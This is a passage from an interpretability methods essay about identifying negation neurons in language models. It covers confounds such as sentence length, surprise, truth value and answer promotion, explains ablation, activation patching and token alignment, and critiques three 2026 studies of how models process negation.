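| Sentence | Detector for "not" | Counter of negation cues | Neuron for the resulting meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is now possible. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
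| The task is not possible. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The task is now impossible. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The task is not impossible. | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A neuron that responds to sentence negation as a grammatical operation would have the same values as the detector for "not", since "not" negates the sentence both times it occurs. The reordered door sentences are therefore needed to distinguish the two. "Not impossible" is also a little weaker than "possible", so a real neuron might have a value between 0 and 1 in the last row. As with other affixal pairs, the test needs more than one adjective.

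Invented words can show whether a response to "impossible" comes from the prefix or from the familiar word. Truong and colleagues made up 11 words, including "plawic" and "tepable", and listed affixes that do not negate, such as "semi-" and "inter-". They asked models whether words built from these parts contained a negation. A neuron study could compare "The task is untepable." with "The task is semitepable.", keeping only pairs with equal token counts.

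### Surprise, truth value and the next word

Replacing "now" with "not" also changes how predictable the sentence is. The surprise of a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand, so a token with probability 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits. The researcher can use these probabilities, which are part of the model's ordinary output, to pick some frames in which "not" is the more surprising word and others in which the control word is. If the swapped word is the fourth token, a neuron whose value is 0.1 times that token's surprise will be higher in the negated sentences only in the first set of frames, while a neuron that is 0.2 higher in negated sentences will be higher in both sets.

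| Frame | Surprise of "not" | Surprise of "now" | Difference for the surprise neuron | Difference for the negation neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 bits | 4 bits | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 bits | 6 bits | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The two neurons look the same when tested only on frames like A. When activation is read at the last token, the predictability of the later words also matters, because "open" may be less expected after "not" than after "now".

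Varying the pair of words can control for word frequency in a similar way. "Not" is much more common than "indeed", but "never" is probably rarer than "now". If a neuron responds to common words, the difference in its activation between the negated sentence and its match would change sign from the first pair to the second.

In sets built from facts, truth can be confounded with negation. If every affirmative sentence is true, every negated one is false, and a neuron that responds to truth will respond differently to the two sentences in every pair. The solution is to include false affirmative sentences and true negated ones, each seven tokens long. The door sentences don't have this problem because nothing in them establishes whether the door is open.

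| Sentence | True? | Negation neuron | Truth neuron | Word-association neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is indeed an animal. | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A dog is not an animal. | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A dog is indeed a plant. | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A dog is not a plant. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over all four rows, the truth neuron averages 0.5 for both affirmative and negated sentences, though the first two rows alone would suggest that negation suppresses it. The word-association neuron responds to "dog" and "animal" occurring together and is unaffected by "not". Someone searching for truth neurons with only affirmative sentences could easily mistake it for one.

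The last explanation is that the neuron promotes a particular answer. After "What is not the capital of Spain?" a model that handles the negation will favor another city, and neurons that promote "Paris" will be more active than after the original question. Yoon and colleagues found that many of their high-ranking neurons promote particular candidates in this way, and that they favor similar candidates within a category even when the original answers differ. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, and one latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe". This latent helps to answer a negated question, but it may be just as active in an ordinary sentence about Windows.

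To test whether a neuron responds to the answer rather than to negation, the researcher can compare the negated question with an affirmative one that has the same answer. If the model outputs "Paris" for both "What is not the capital of Spain?" and "What is now the capital of France?", a neuron that is equally active in both probably responds to the answer.

Negated questions to which the model repeats its old answer also help. If a neuron's activation changes on these too, the neuron isn't simply following a new answer, although the old answer may have become less probable. Yoon and colleagues made this comparison for an attention head in Gemma 3 12B. The head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model gave a new answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the old one. The head reacts to the negated question even when the answer stays the same.

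### Information that the model encodes and information that it uses

A neuron can pass all of these tests and still play no part in how the model handles negation. Antverg and Belinkov distinguish between information that neurons encode, which a classifier can read from them, and information that the model uses. They ranked neurons for grammatical attributes in three ways, then changed the top neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The ranking by mean difference was not the best for training classifiers, but changing its top neurons affected the model more than changing those from the two classifier-based rankings. The encoded and used information only partly overlapped.

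Ablation is the simplest way to test whether a model uses a neuron for negation. The researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and lets the rest of the model run normally. If the model uses the neuron for negation, it should handle negated sentences worse than it did before the ablation.

Disabling a candidate negation neuron might make a model worse at everything, not just negation. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) controlled for this kind of general damage in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They selected about 1% of the neurons in each layer, ones that give very different outputs for similar inputs, and set those neurons' negative input values to zero. This made the models worse at predicting ordinary text and much worse on grammar tests. They then did the same to other neurons until predictions of ordinary text were equally bad, which took between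 20 and 50% of each layer, depending on the model. Grammar scores hardly changed, so general damage can't explain the original drop. A study of negation neurons could use the same control, with negated sentences in place of the grammar tests.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another sentence. The researcher runs the model on the affirmative sentence and stores the neuron's activation, then substitutes that value when running the model on the negated sentence. If the output moves towards that of the affirmative sentence, the neuron's change in activation contributed to the difference between the two outputs.

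Yoon and colleagues measure this movement with the gap $g$, the log-probability of the model's new answer minus that of its original answer:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{patched}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{original}}} .$$

For example, if the gap is −6 for the original question, 2 for the negated one and 0 after patching, the shift is 2/8, or 25%. A shift of 100% would restore the original preference completely.

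### Aligning tokens in sentences of unequal length

Patching requires a rule for matching tokens in one sentence to tokens in the other. For the original door pair, three plausible rules produce different matches. The table shows, for each token in the negated sentence, which token's activation from the affirmative sentence would replace its own.

| Token in "The door is not open." | Same position | Same distance from the end | Same word |
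|---|---|---|---|
| The | The | none | The |
| door | door | The | door |
| is | is | door | is |
| not | open | is | none |
| open | . | open | open |
| . | none | . | . |

Matching by position would put the full stop's activation on "open", and the output would probably change for reasons unrelated to negation. Matching from the end similarly misaligns the tokens before the cue. Matching by word is the most sensible rule, but it leaves "not" with no matching token, so the researcher can't patch the cue. Contractions are also a problem because neither of the two tokens in "isn't" matches " is".

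Even matching the tokens correctly doesn't remove the length difference. The words after the cue are still one position later in the longer sentence, so patching them transfers the effects of both position and polarity. In a length-matched pair with "now" and "not", all three rules give the same match, and every token has a partner at the same position.

### Three studies of how models process negation

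Three studies from 2026 used these methods on negation.

| Study | Pairs | Difference between the prompts | What they changed | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Mofael and colleagues | 12,000 | The cue, which usually adds tokens | Attention heads in GPT-2 Small | Random heads, and replacing activations with themselves |
| Zhou and colleagues | 648 | "Indeed" or "not" in the printed examples | Attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Random answer words |
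| Yoon and colleagues | 105,048 | "Not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" | Heads and neurons, mainly in Gemma 3 12B | Random heads and neurons from the same layers |

All three studies intervene at the last token of the prompt, so for that step they only need to match the last tokens of the two prompts. Yoon and colleagues also patch other words, which they match by word. One of Zhou and colleagues' methods needs no second sentence. In chosen layers, it lets the last token attend only to itself and the first token.

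Al Mofael and colleagues ran their interventions on a subset of 1,340 sentences about abilities, with 268 pairs for each of five cues. Their score was the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative prompt minus its log-probability after the negated one. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6. Zeroing their outputs in the negated run raised the score for all five cues, while zeroing random heads had little effect. One of the cues is "cannot", which has the same number of tokens as "can" in GPT-2, so the effect does not depend on a length difference.

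The score is harder to interpret. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive value as a failure to process negation. But if the target were "Paris", a model that understood "The capital of France is not" should make it less probable, and the score would be positive. Any damage that made the target less probable in the negated run would also raise the score. Removing random heads is a weak control for this because it may do less damage, and a control like Kong and colleagues' would be better. On 360 pairs of natural sentences, removing the heads changed the average from 0.762 to 0.755, a tiny effect in the opposite direction. GPT-2 Small may also be a poor choice of model, since Tariq and colleagues found that it performed close to chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present.

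Zhou and colleagues found a large gap between models' answers and their internal processing. Six models preferred the correct answer for 92 to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of negated ones, yet negation moved their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, whereas blocking it from layer 17 onward raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. Some late layers apparently promote the affirmative answer and override the earlier processing. The output of the middle layers often already pointed to a suitable alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas".

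They also trained a classifier on the last token of the phrase after the cue, such as "amphibian" in "not an amphibian". By layer 4 it could distinguish affirmative from negated prompts almost perfectly. If the affirmative prompts all contain "indeed", length can't explain this result, but the classifier only has to detect whether "indeed" or "not" appeared earlier in the prompt. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that the model encodes the cue, while the blocking experiments give better evidence about whether the model uses it.

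The study by Yoon and colleagues is the only one of the three that changes individual feed-forward neurons. They ranked 353,280 neurons in the later layers of Gemma 3 12B with the gradient-based score described earlier. They selected the top 256 on training questions and tested them on 1,540 new pairs in which the model had given a suitable new answer. Patching in the activations from the original question shifted the gap by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The model's original answer returned in 43.6% of cases, up from 4.6% without patching. Its log-probability rose by 4.05 on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 57.

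In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the neuron result was similar, at 22.0% compared with −0.3%. Subtracting the average difference between negated and original prompts at layer 24 had less consistent effects across models. It restored the original answer in 41.8% of cases in Gemma 3 12B but had practically no effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

In Gemma 3 12B, hardly any of the effect of negation passed directly from the cue to the last token. Most of it went first to words after the cue, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and reached the last token in layers 22 to 25. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, which also compared prompts with and without an inserted cue, describes a similar route in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Negation neurons might therefore be easier to find at the words after the cue than at the last token. But in unmatched pairs, the inserted cue also shifts those words to later positions,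 so the agreement between the two studies doesn't rule out an effect of length.

Neither Al Mofael and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues report a control with a neutral inserted word, though "indeed" may serve as one in Zhou and colleagues' prompts. Without such a control, it is unclear how much of the change in each of Yoon and colleagues' selected neurons comes from negation rather than from inserting any word at all.

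### Could a length neuron bring back the original answer?

An obvious objection to worrying about length here is that if restoring a set of neurons brings back "Madrid", those neurons must have influenced the answer, and a neuron that only tracks length should not affect which city the model outputs.

Patching tests how a neuron affects the output, while the question about length is what activates it. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' latent in Gemma-3-4B activates on negation markers, but adding or removing its direction changed the polarity of at least 91% of translations in each of four languages. That effect would not have shown whether the latent responds to the marker or to the meaning.

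The same could happen with length. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 times the position of the last token, which is 7 in the original question and 8 in the negated one, and each rise of 0.1 moves the gap by 2 in favor of "Paris". With the gaps from the earlier example, −6 and 2, restoring this neuron gives a shift of 25%, although it responds only to length. Inserting "now" would move the gap from −6 to −4, but the model would still answer "Madrid", so the effect would not be visible from the answers alone.

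This could explain the whole result, but it's not very likely to. A model with such a neuron would become less sure of "Madrid" whenever a question about Spain got longer, and training should discourage that. The objection is therefore fairly convincing for the 256 neurons as a group.

It is much weaker for any single neuron in the group. Write the change in neuron $j$ as $p_j + \ell_j$, where $p_j$ comes from negation and $\ell_j$ from the extra token, and let $w_j$ be the neuron's effect on the gap per unit of activation. Restoring the group moves the gap back by approximately

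$$\sum_j w_j\,(p_j + \ell_j) .$$

The ranking uses the same product for each neuron, so a neuron with $p_j = 0$ can still rank high if $w_j$ is large. The group could include a few dozen such neurons without changing the total much, especially if their effects partly cancel. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule them out, because random neurons mostly have small products whatever activates them.

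To separate the two parts, the researcher could patch the negated question with activations from a neutral prompt, "What is now the capital of Spain?", instead of "What is the capital of Spain?" The neutral prompt is as long as the negated question, so $\ell_j$ stays in place and patching removes only $p_j$, apart from any response to "now". If the shift stayed near 24.7%, length would have contributed little. If it dropped to 10%, the extra token or the control word would account for more than half of the original shift. The stored activations would also show which of the 256 neurons change as much for "now" as for "not".

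### Length as a clue to negation

Matching sentence lengths could also remove part of the mechanism a model uses to detect negation. If negated sentences are longer in natural text, the model might have learned to treat length as evidence of negation.

In natural text, though, one extra token is very weak evidence of negation. Suppose affirmative sentences average 20 tokens and negated ones 21, both with a standard deviation of 10, and that one sentence in ten is negated. Learning that a sentence has 30 tokens raises the probability of negation from 10% to only 10.9%. Classifying sentences by length alone would give an AUC of 0.53. Length identifies the negated sentence perfectly only in minimal pairs, where the two sentences are otherwise the same.

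The negation cue is also in the model's input, so sentence length is mostly redundant as a clue to negation. Length could help more when the cue is hard to recognise, as with some negative prefixes, but common words such as "impossible" add no tokens in GPT-2, so length wouldn't help with those.

A model could still have learned to use length as a cue for negation, and patching might reveal a length neuron that affects how the model answers negated questions. That would be worth knowing, but it would be wrong to call the neuron a "negation neuron", because it would be just as active in a long affirmative sentence and would not respond to the negation in a short one such as "The door cannot open."
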